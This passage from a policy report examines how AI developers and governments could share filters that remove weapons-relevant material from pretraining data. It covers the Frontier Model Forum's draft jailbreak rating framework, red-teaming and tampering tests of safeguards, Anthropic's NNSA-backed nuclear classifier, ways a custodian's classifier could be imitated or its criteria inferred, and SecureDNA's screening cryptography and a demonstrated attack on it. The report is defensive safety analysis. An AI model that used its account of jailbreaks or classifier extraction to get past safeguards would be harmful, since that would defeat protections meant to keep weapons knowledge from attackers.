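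The plan suggests that the three companies would accept common tests, which is a smaller step than giving each other training materials. None of the reported functions involves pooling data. A testing standard could still encourage filtering if it required developers to report what they removed and how well the filter worked. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A filter standard written by these three companies would probably meet the same objection, especially if only they could afford to comply.

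In November the FMF published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes in detail. It gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools.
- Capability scope is the range of cyber attacks for which it works.
- Ease of deployment depends on how much skill and human effort it requires.
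- Ease of discovery depends on the money, access and equipment that someone would need to find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the score for capability gain limits how far the others can raise or lower it. The draft covers cyber attacks. The FMF is taking comments on it until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. The text closely resembles a draft that Anthropic had worked on with partners in Glasswing, its programme that gives security specialists access to advanced models. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic helped with the FMF's version.

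A common rating lets companies tell each other how serious a jailbreak is before they decide whether to share it. They could rate filter errors similarly, by how much a missed document adds to what is easily available and how many topics the error affects. But the FMF measures capability gain against what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak's score may fall over time as other tools improve. Developers can adjust a deployed model's safeguards as that happens, but when they choose what to filter, they have to guess which information will remain dangerous for as long as people use the model.

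More companies are willing to make general promises. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined the "Paris call" in November. They agreed to disclose risks, give early warnings and allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The call includes developers from outside the FMF, but it doesn't create a channel for exchanging sensitive material.

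### Has any company given another its filter?

The FMF's announcement, progress update and May brief don't mention any transfer of a pretraining filter or hazard labels between companies. Meserole's testimony and the press reports on model copying and the proposed standards body don't mention one either. Goldman did report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters, but for its own open-weight model.

Developers could be sharing filters or advice on filtering confidentially. FMF members exchange material privately, and the FMF describes that material publicly only in broad terms. The "enhanced safety protocols" it mentions could include advice on filtering. Two companies could also make a private arrangement and have no reason to announce it. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because developers disclose so little about their filters that a borrowed one would look much the same as one built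 in-house.

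## What can governments add, and what have they added so far?

Governments know things about weapons that companies do not. They employ people with clearance to use that knowledge, have secure facilities where those people can test models, and can lawfully handle secrets that companies cannot. They also deal with several developers at once, so they could notice a gap that no single company would see. So far they have used these advantages mainly to test finished models and, in one case, to help screen conversations. UK AISI helped build and test the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but that work used no classified knowledge.

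### Why secret knowledge is hard to put into a filter

Whoever builds a filter needs to know which public documents are dangerous, but doesn't need to know the secrets. An expert who does know them can best judge which documents are dangerous. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 an undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips showed how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. A labeller without clearance might read the same sources and not recognise which ones mattered.

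But the expert's judgement also reveals information. If an official marks one of two nearly identical papers as hazardous and the other as harmless, anyone who compares them learns which detail matters, from a more authoritative source than any textbook. Thousands of such labels could reveal much of what the government wants to hide, even if every document is public. Explaining a filter's mistakes creates the same problem, because the reason a missed document is dangerous may be secret even if the document is public.

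Officials could avoid much of this by testing a filter instead of labelling its training data. A developer would deliver its classifier to a secure facility, officials would run it on a secret test set, and the developer would receive a recall figure. The developer would learn whether the filter worked, but not how to repair it. Repeated tests could still reveal something about the test set if the developer changed one thing at a time and resubmitted the classifier, so officials might have to limit the number of attempts or give only a rough grade. Results for each subject would help the developer more, but would also reveal more.

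Under the "born secret" rule of the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who never had access to classified material. Princeton CITP considers whether the rule could apply to an AI model. If a developer can prevent a model from communicating nuclear secrets, perhaps only the outputs, not the model itself, would be secret. This argument is easier to make for a closed model, whose developer can screen its outputs, than for an open-weight one. A pretraining filter might therefore help an open-weight developer legally as well as practically.

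### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the best-documented case of a safeguard that draws on classified knowledge. The company developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. They began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

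After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes these as a way to tell worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, so officials could share the criteria without the secret facts behind them. Anthropic then turned the criteria into a classifier.

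The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of harmful and harmless prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

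The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Since all its errors were harmful prompts it missed, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would have a better than 40% chance of flagging none of the 80. The scores may also be slightly too high if Anthropic reported results on prompts it had used to refine the classifier.

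When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude, it wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic reported no error rates for real conversations, so the evidence that the classifier works outside the test is encouraging but anecdotal.

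The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. It hoped other developers would build similar safeguards with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily implement the tool. It is less clear what they would receive. A description of the method would help a company start its own project with the NNSA, while the risk indicators or the finished classifier could save it a year of red-teaming.

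Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, considers the project security theatre. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Phillips's design suggests that public sources can take someone further than her argument implies. But her argument supports paying more attention to training data, because that data limits what a jailbreak can get out of a model.

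### What would change for pretraining data

The nuclear classifier screens conversations, and the NNSA's indicators may not work well on documents. A user's requests may reveal part of the danger in a conversation, but a physics lecture contains the same words whether a student or a weapon-maker reads it. To filter documents, the NNSA would have to define hazardous content without relying on anyone's apparent purpose, and that definition would probably come closer to describing the secrets themselves.

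Real papers and web pages would also have to replace the artificial prompts, since artificial test documents misled Chen and colleagues. NNSA staff would have to spend much longer reading them than they spent on the prompts. Their labels would also be more sensitive because, unlike labels on invented prompts, they would show a weapon-maker which published sources to read.

Hazardous documents are also much rarer in a corpus than harmful prompts were in the test, so false positives would matter more. Many of them would probably be documents about nuclear medicine, reactor engineering and history. A developer could copy Anthropic's second check by reviewing related documents together, as long as it did so before training.

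Cleared experts might contribute more easily by testing models than by labelling documents. A developer could give the NNSA two small models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, neither trained to refuse requests. The agency could then report whether filtering had removed knowledge that matters for weapons. This would use the same secure testing that the NNSA has already done for Anthropic, and officials wouldn't have to say which documents were dangerous. If the filtering had failed, the developer would still have to work out why on its own.

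### UK AISI's part in *Deep Ignorance*

UK AISI contributed researchers to *Deep Ignorance* rather than secret information. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI came up with the idea. Kyle O'Brien, also at EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining. Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the comparison of filtering with other safeguards and the tampering experiments, which tried to undo them. Several of his colleagues gave technical support or advice. The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British computing cluster, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filters.

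This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a government institute has no product to sell and less reason than a developer to be lenient with the filter. It also had an advantage over the nuclear project. O'Brien and colleagues used only existing proxy data, so they could publish their code and models for any developer to use, including those that an American security agency would never work with. The disadvantage is that apparently nobody with classified knowledge checked how well the proxy data match the real hazards, since the researchers report no such check.

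In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), Casper, of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called filtering a powerful tool for balancing safety and innovation in open-source AI. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the institute's safeguards team, similarly rates careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open-weight models, though it describes its ratings as best guesses. UK AISI may have learned more about companies' filters than the companies have published, but that doesn't help a small developer that has to build its own.

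### Do the testing agreements cover filters?

CAISI's published agreements concern models. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists testing before and after release, and research into capabilities and security. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

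The announcement doesn't mention training data or filters, but the terms it does use, information-sharing and "targeted research", are broad enough to include them, and the agreements themselves may contain more. CAISI could also learn something about filters from its existing tests. If four models without safeguards couldn't answer a sensitive question and a fifth could, CAISI would have reason to ask what was in the fifth model's training data. Its confidentiality terms would determine whether it could warn the other developers about the subject.

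The British agreement with Google DeepMind comes closer to covering data. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, promise to share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with the institute. But the research they describe concerns models' reasoning, their social and emotional effects on people, and their possible effects on the economy. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will also give UK AISI priority access to its frontier models and exchange technical information about their capabilities and effects. The memorandum runs for 36 months and isn't legally binding. Neither document mentions filtering, though it would fit within the memorandum's joint research on AI safety.

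Anthropic has already given US CAISI and UK AISI much of the information and access that an outside tester of a pretraining filter would need, though for its deployed classifiers rather than for such a filter. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) says they tested several versions of the classifiers and could see the scores directly. Anthropic also told them how its safeguards worked and what weaknesses were known, and shared a detailed content policy with specific prohibited requests. The testers found serious flaws, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

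A developer could share a pretraining filter with the institutes on similar terms. It would give them the filter's definition, error reports and access to its scores, and government testers would look for hazardous documents that the filter missed. Only that developer would benefit at first, because under Anthropic's arrangement the company gives material to two governments and they report their findings back to it. To help other developers, the institutes would need permission to pass on general lessons.

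### What operates and what is only proposed

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, June 2026), deals with cybersecurity and contains no provision for sharing hazard labels or filters. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also tells them to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

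Some of its provisions could still serve as a template for sharing filters. Access to models must come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, limits on use, and precautions against insiders, all of which a developer would want before handing over a filter. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies taking part may face more searching questions about their training data. Officials could then ask about filtering, though a company could decline to take part.

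The order also led to Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. At the launch in July, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving flaws, ranking them by urgency and coordinating checks. One of its aims is to stop organisations from scanning for the same flaws, and a filter pool would similarly stop developers from paying for the same labels. But nobody can patch hazardous knowledge, so Gold Eagle can't simply add hazard labels to its list of flaws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left open how companies would join and how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive information.

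The draft Great American AI Act is a more general proposal in Congress, which its sponsors published for comment in June 2026 before formally introducing it. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would write voluntary standards, and other agencies would set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. The draft would also establish in law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supplies data and other resources to AI developers. The testbeds or the research resource could perhaps offer a shared test set or a hosted classifier, but the reported plans include neither.

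The draft would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that such reporting typically goes from companies to an authority, while sharing goes in several directions. It warned against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting duties. A developer would be less willing to tell CAISI what its filter had missed if the same message could start an official investigation.

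The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. Developers that sign the code describe their safeguards to the AI Office. This could let the office see what safeguards different companies use, but the code doesn't set up an exchange of labels or classifiers.

International cooperation also concentrates on testing. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement between Britain and Australia to share expertise on AI risks and testing, do joint research on managing those risks, and support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Joint research could include filters, but sharing classified labels across borders would be harder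 than sharing methods, because each government has its own secrets and rules.

| Arrangement | Status | Coverage of filters or training data |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic's nuclear classifier | In use since 2025 | Conversations only |
| UK AISI's work on *Deep Ignorance* | Published in 2025 | A full biology filter, built with proxy data |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Operating | Not mentioned in the announcement |
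| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind | Operating, not binding | "Data" mentioned, but not filters |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026 | None; concerns cyber abilities |
| Gold Eagle | Operating since July 2026 | None; concerns software flaws |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | No filter programme reported |
| EU code of practice | Operating, voluntary | Filtering as an example; no exchange |
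| UK–Australia memorandum | Signed by May 2026 | Broad research aims; filters not named |

### Politics, secrecy and influence over what models learn

American policy on AI has changed quickly. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, and the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from making AI systems safe towards protecting them and the country from attack. CAISI got a new name and mission in 2025. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its director left that July after three months in the job. A filter needs steadier support, because the hazardous literature grows and the filter must be tested again on each new corpus.

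The nuclear project began under President Biden and produced its classifier under President Trump. It survived the same changes probably because no administration wants nuclear weapons to spread and the NNSA's main work doesn't depend on AI policy. A developer could further reduce the risk from such changes by keeping its own copy of whatever it builds with an agency. If the agency withdrew, the filter would still run, but it would gradually become out of date, and no cleared expert would check it.

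Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge a government's help. Semafor reported in August that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating models' cyber risks. AI safety advocates have criticised this, but Semafor's columnist replied that the process is mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private. That defence is weaker for a filter, because its mistakes affect every user of the model and a developer may cite the government's approval when telling the public that the model is safe.

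Outsiders could measure a secret filter's false positive rate without classified knowledge, by submitting ordinary textbooks, medical papers and histories and counting how many it would remove. Recall is harder to measure because it requires the hazardous documents. Cleared reviewers from outside the agency could measure it and publish an overall figure, although the public would have to trust them too.

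A government that supplies secret labels could also use them to keep legitimate knowledge out of models. It might mark documents about a nuclear accident or a disputed weapons programme as hazardous because they are embarrassing, and a developer without clearance couldn't tell. There is no evidence that the NNSA or UK AISI has done anything like this. But the American government has recently put considerable pressure on developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for about two weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted customers. Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the administration's AI policy and was about to join OpenAI, said its requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration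 itself".

Because officials have that much power over releases, developers may treat a voluntary list of hazardous documents as an order. A published definition, limited to CBRN weapons, would make it easier to notice when the government's labels extend to history or politics. Developers should also make the final decision on each disputed document and let independent readers see a sample of what the government's labels removed. Only readers with security clearance could see the most sensitive documents in that sample, so the public would still have to trust some of the government's judgements.

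## Should one trusted body hold the shared data and filters?

Developers and governments that want to share hazard labels can give every recipient a copy or leave the labels with one shared custodian. Nobody appears to have published a full plan for a custodian of pretraining filters, but several groups have proposed or built bodies that would do some of its work.

*When AI Meets Biology*, published by Microsoft, describes the closest working example of such a body. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. Instead of publishing the sensitive data and code, they left them with a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. An expert committee decides, and successful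 applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz calls this the first such arrangement for a scientific publication. The arrangement covers the results of one study, whereas a custodian of filters would have to serve companies that screen billions of documents.

### Fewer copies, but a bigger prize

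If ten developers shared labels in pairs, they would need 45 agreements, and each would end up with a copy of the whole pool. With a custodian, they would need ten agreements, and the custodian could hold the only copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen. If the risks are independent, there is about an 18% chance each year that at least one of ten holders has its copy stolen. Ten copies would be safer than one only if the custodian were more than about nine times as likely to be robbed as a typical developer.

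That comparison assumes the developers will pool their labels anyway. If each company keeps its own, a thief who breaks into one gets only that company's collection. A custodian's collection would be larger and better checked, so it would attract more capable thieves, including governments. It would also be more useful to anyone who wanted to retrain a filtered model.

A custodian can also keep the data and filters up to date for everyone. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for custom DNA against a database of hazards. Baum, Berlips and colleagues regard out-of-date copies as a major weakness of any system that distributes its database, so SecureDNA keeps a single copy and updates it daily. Filters don't need daily updates, because developers assemble a new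 corpus much less often than laboratories order DNA. But a developer that downloaded its labels a year ago would miss any topic experts had added since.

Small developers would gain most from dealing with a single body. A non-profit laboratory has little to offer Google or OpenAI in a negotiation, but it could meet a custodian's published conditions.

The custodian would also have a lot of power, because it would decide who gets a filter and, unless recipients can change the definition, what their models don't learn. Tse and colleagues point out that research hasn't established which training content leads to which abilities, so a single definition could be wrong in ways that nobody can yet detect. The definition might also grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that developers could filter out text that might make a model behave badly, such as stories about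 AI systems that turn against people, or information about how researchers test for scheming. There may be good reasons to remove such text, but a body set up to deal with weapons should not be able to add it to the definition on its own authority.

An outage at the custodian would matter less than one in DNA screening, which could hold up every customer's order. A developer could wait a few days or use the previous version of the filter. It would be more serious if the custodian lost its funding, because the labels would become outdated and someone would still have to guard them.

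### Who should run it?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is one advocate of a government role. Its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) asked the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to develop tools that detect highly sensitive biological data in training sets, and to set up a forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could share information. War on the Rocks reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy more recently proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". That body would handle warnings about threats, which are much easier to share than a classifier.

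The Frontier Model Forum, which wants to host safety tools itself, would be the obvious industry custodian. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) prefer an independent public board for the pathogen data used to train biological models. They think complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for these data and want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. Their objection to self-regulation applies at least as strongly to companies judging their own training data.

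In a federation, each company or government would keep its own labels instead of putting them in a central store. The members would agree on common rules and combine only what they needed.

| Custodian | Access to secrets | Trust of competitors | Small and foreign developers | Accountability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Good | Mixed: no rival product, but close to regulators | Poor for some foreign developers | To legislators and courts, though secrecy limits scrutiny | Depends on elections and budgets |
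| Industry body | Poor | Good among members | Depends on members' generosity | Mainly to the companies that pay | Depends on members' fees |
| Independent non-profit | Poor unless its staff have clearance | Good if no single donor dominates | Good | To its board and donors, unless a law adds duties | Good with an endowment |
| Federation | Each government keeps its own | Good, since nobody holds everything | Depends on each holder | Weak, because holders can blame each other | Can survive the loss of a member |

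A government institute would have the best access to secrets, but companies might be wary of showing it their mistakes, and the government has aims for AI besides safety. Axios reports that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets to speed up research. An agency under pressure to help that effort might define hazardous biology too narrowly, and a security agency might define it too broadly.

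A non-profit probably has the best chance of serving developers in rival countries. SecureDNA belongs to a Swiss foundation, and its creators include researchers in the United States, Europe and China. They took no government money so that they could stay neutral. Z.ai might accept a filter from a similar organisation, which might be allowed to provide one, though export rules would still apply to some of the material.

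A non-profit's usual weakness is funding. To address this, Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and distribution permanently, and arranged for other trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS could not continue. An endowment also protects a custodian from donors who threaten to withdraw funding. A pool of filters would need a much larger endowment, because experts would have to keep labelling new text.

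It may be best to divide the work. A non-profit could hold labels based on published science and distribute the filters, and government institutes could test those filters against secret examples. The non-profit would then have no state secrets to leak, and the governments would not need to see anyone's corpus.

### Four ways to use a shared classifier

The custodian also has to decide where to run the classifier on the developer's text. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, would be about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in about 13 hours.

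Scoring the text takes longer than sending it. This corpus is about 30 times the size of the one that O'Brien and colleagues filtered in a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. With the same equipment and kind of filter, the custodian would need about 45 days for a single customer. It could shorten this by renting more processors. The larger obstacle is that the developer would have to hand over its corpus, which conflicts with the secrecy about pretraining that Biderman described to Goldman.

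The developer would send about 5 terabytes if a local blocklist first cleared the same share of its text as O'Brien and colleagues' list cleared of their documents. The custodian would still see most of the developer's technical biology text, and the developer would need a copy of the blocklist.

One advantage of central scoring is that the custodian could use a better model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University on openness and AI safety, suggests that developers clean data with a larger, slower classifier than the one they use on live conversations. A classifier that missed something in a conversation would miss it again in the training data.

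The custodian could install a sealed classifier on the developer's machines instead of receiving text. The developer feeds in documents and gets scores back, but special hardware keeps the classifier encrypted in memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it, a technique called confidential computing. The corpus stays private, but everyone has to trust the hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that hiding sensitive data durably in this way is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. The equipment is also expensive and hard for academic researchers to obtain.

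Releasing the classifier's weights to vetted users is simpler. The custodian could hide a different mark in each copy to trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Bloomfield and colleagues note that such marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the material, and that a thief must not be able to plant another user's mark. Marks may discourage leaks but can't undo them. Weights can also contain traces of the training examples. For models trained on the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid anyone to take the raw weights out of the secure facility.

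Developers can also use federated learning to train a joint classifier without exchanging text. Each company trains the same starting model on its own labels and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the improved model for another round. The companies have to use compatible systems and agree on what the labels mean. Poisoned labels would also be harder to find, because nobody could inspect another company's examples. Every member ends up with the classifier's weights unless a custodian keeps the finished model sealed.

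| Method | What the custodian learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian scores the text | All the text it receives | Scores for its own documents |
| Sealed classifier at the developer | Little more than how much the developer uses it | Scores, and the classifier too if the seal fails |
| Weights released to vetted users | Who has a copy | The classifier, and possibly traces of its training examples |
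| Joint training | Parameter changes, which can reveal something about the labels | The joint classifier, but not the others' text |

Even central scoring would not keep the classifier's criteria secret for long, because users could infer them by submitting slightly different versions of a document. A custodian could make this harder by returning only "keep" or "remove" and by blocking accounts that submit many near-identical documents.

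Ordinary use reveals much more about the classifier. At the average document length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, 15 trillion tokens make about 12 billion documents, of which a blocklist might send 1 billion for scoring. An honest developer would then receive about 5,000 times as many labelled documents as the roughly 198,000 O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier. That is probably enough to train a good imitation of the custodian's classifier. The custodian can't prevent this by limiting queries, because the developer needs all 1 billion scores to clean its corpus.

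The developer would also know which documents the filter had flagged for removal. If the corpus came from the public web, the list of flagged documents would show where to find dangerous material. A custodian therefore has to vet its customers carefully even if it never gives them the classifier, and it should require them to delete the flagged documents and the scores.

### How SecureDNA hides both the orders and the list

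SecureDNA solves a similar problem for DNA. A company that makes DNA doesn't want outsiders to see its customers' orders, which may be trade secrets, and the custodian doesn't want anyone to see the full list of hazards. The check works as follows:

1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces. It uses pieces of 30 or 42 DNA letters, along with pieces of 20 amino acids from the proteins the DNA could encode.
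2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends the result to several computers called keyservers. Each keyserver applies its share of a secret key without learning what the piece was.
3. The software combines the replies and removes the random number. It now has a code for the piece that nobody could have calculated without the key.
4. It sends the code to a database that contains only the codes of hazardous pieces, and the database server looks for a match.
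5. The server accepts the order, raises an alert or denies the order. It also returns a signed receipt with the time and the version of the database.

Let x be a piece of DNA and M a function that turns it into an element of a mathematical group. The software picks a random number β and sends the keyservers X = M(x)^β. Keyserver i has a share kᵢ of the key k and returns X^(kᵢλᵢ), where the λᵢ are public numbers chosen so that the sum of all the kᵢλᵢ is k. The software multiplies the replies to get X^k, then raises that to the power 1/β, which cancels the random number and gives M(x)^k. The database can compare the result with its own list.

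The secret key is necessary because the pieces are so short. With an ordinary code, anyone could calculate the codes of all known pathogens and look for them in the database. In SecureDNA they would have to query the keyservers, which limit the rate of requests. Stealing the key would require breaking into several keyservers before the system next changes their shares. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of the five keyservers can answer a request.

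The check reveals to the database server roughly how long an order is, and possibly that two customers ordered some of the same pieces. If there is a match, the check also reveals to the server which coded entry matched, and the DNA company learns that the order contains a hazard, which is the purpose of the check.

The system performed well on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies had already made. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched. The prototype cost only about $8,000 a year to run, and Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the world's DNA orders for five years.

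The finished system was less secure than the mathematics suggested. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the keyservers and the database did not reliably identify who was contacting them. An attacker who got an honest DNA company to connect to a corrupted server could pose as that company and get round the limit on requests. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration of the attack, and SecureDNA has since adopted their repair.

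They also found that the foundation remains the single root of trust, because it releases the software and issues the certificates that all the others depend on. Splitting the key between several servers therefore didn't remove the need for a central body. A federation of filter-holders would probably also have to trust a central body.

### Why the same trick doesn't work for prose

SecureDNA can hide the text it checks because it only has to test whether two pieces are identical. Experts can list the dangerous sequences beforehand, along with many variants that would probably work as well, and remove from the list any piece that also occurs in harmless genes. Databases of known child-abuse images and terrorist videos serve a similarly simple purpose, which is to find copies of material already identified.

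A writer can explain the same laboratory method in many ways, and in any language, without repeating a sentence. Changing one word changes the whole code, so a coded list wouldn't match a paraphrase. No one could list every dangerous sentence in advance either, because whether a sentence is dangerous often depends on the rest of the page. A classifier has to process the text itself. Cryptographers can run some models on encrypted text, but this takes far more computing than ordinary scoring, which is already slow for a corpus of this size.

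The difference is starting to narrow because DNA screening is becoming easier to evade. The redesigned proteins in Microsoft's study were in effect paraphrases of known ones. After suppliers upgraded their software, they detected an average of 72% of the redesigned proteins, including nearly all of the most hazardous, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Baum and colleagues expect new protein designs to gradually undermine DNA screening too.

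Exact matching could still handle a small part of the filtering. A custodian could keep a coded list of passages from papers that experts consider hazardous, and developers could find copies of those passages in their data without sending any text. Checking the passage that starts at each token of the corpus would require 15 trillion lookups. At the speed of SecureDNA's software, that would take 1,000 processor cores about five months, or about two weeks if a blocklist had first cleared most of the text.

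This would catch papers that many websites have copied word for word. But it wouldn't keep the list secret, because anyone admitted to the system could run published papers through it and see which matched. SecureDNA has the same problem. When Sherman and colleagues described their attack, SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the database secret was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already public. They were more concerned about the few hazards that are new and not yet widely known.

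### Tiered control of biological data

Proposals published in early 2026 would restrict some biological data before AI developers ever get it. These data are mostly genetic sequences and measurements rather than prose, but a custodian of hazard labels could borrow much of the design. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe five levels in detail:

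- **Level 0** contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- **Level 1** contains data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as their genomes. Holders would log who used the data and limit how much anyone could download.
- **Level 2** contains data on certain properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect. Users would have to prove their identity.
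- **Level 3** contains data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment. The holder would approve each use.
- **Level 4** contains data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms. Users would go through screening beforehand, and the strictest monitoring would apply.

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They send their code to a secure facility, run it on data they can't copy, and take away only results that the facility has checked. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. A developer could train a classifier on pooled hazard labels at a custodian's facility. But training AI there would take much more computing power than such facilities usually have. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to help pay for a shared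 platform.

Bloomfield and colleagues have some evidence that controlling data works. In earlier experiments, some of them trained the Evo 2 genome model further on viruses that its developers had left out, and it became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen. Keeping that kind of data from attackers should make it safer to publish a model's weights. The levels are less certain because they are based on the assumption that models need data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire it. The researchers acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread.

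The proposal covers only newly created data. Biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif also favours tiered access, and argues that trying to withdraw data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm public health. Most of the data that future biological models will need doesn't exist yet, so there is still time to control it.

Most hazardous prose has already been published, and a custodian can't restrict access to a paper that thousands of libraries hold. It can restrict access to an expert's judgement that the paper matters, so access levels would make more sense for labels than for documents. A label that marks a whole textbook chapter as doubtful reveals little and could be placed at a low level, while a specialist's note explaining why one paragraph is dangerous would belong at one of the highest.

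### Rules for a custodian

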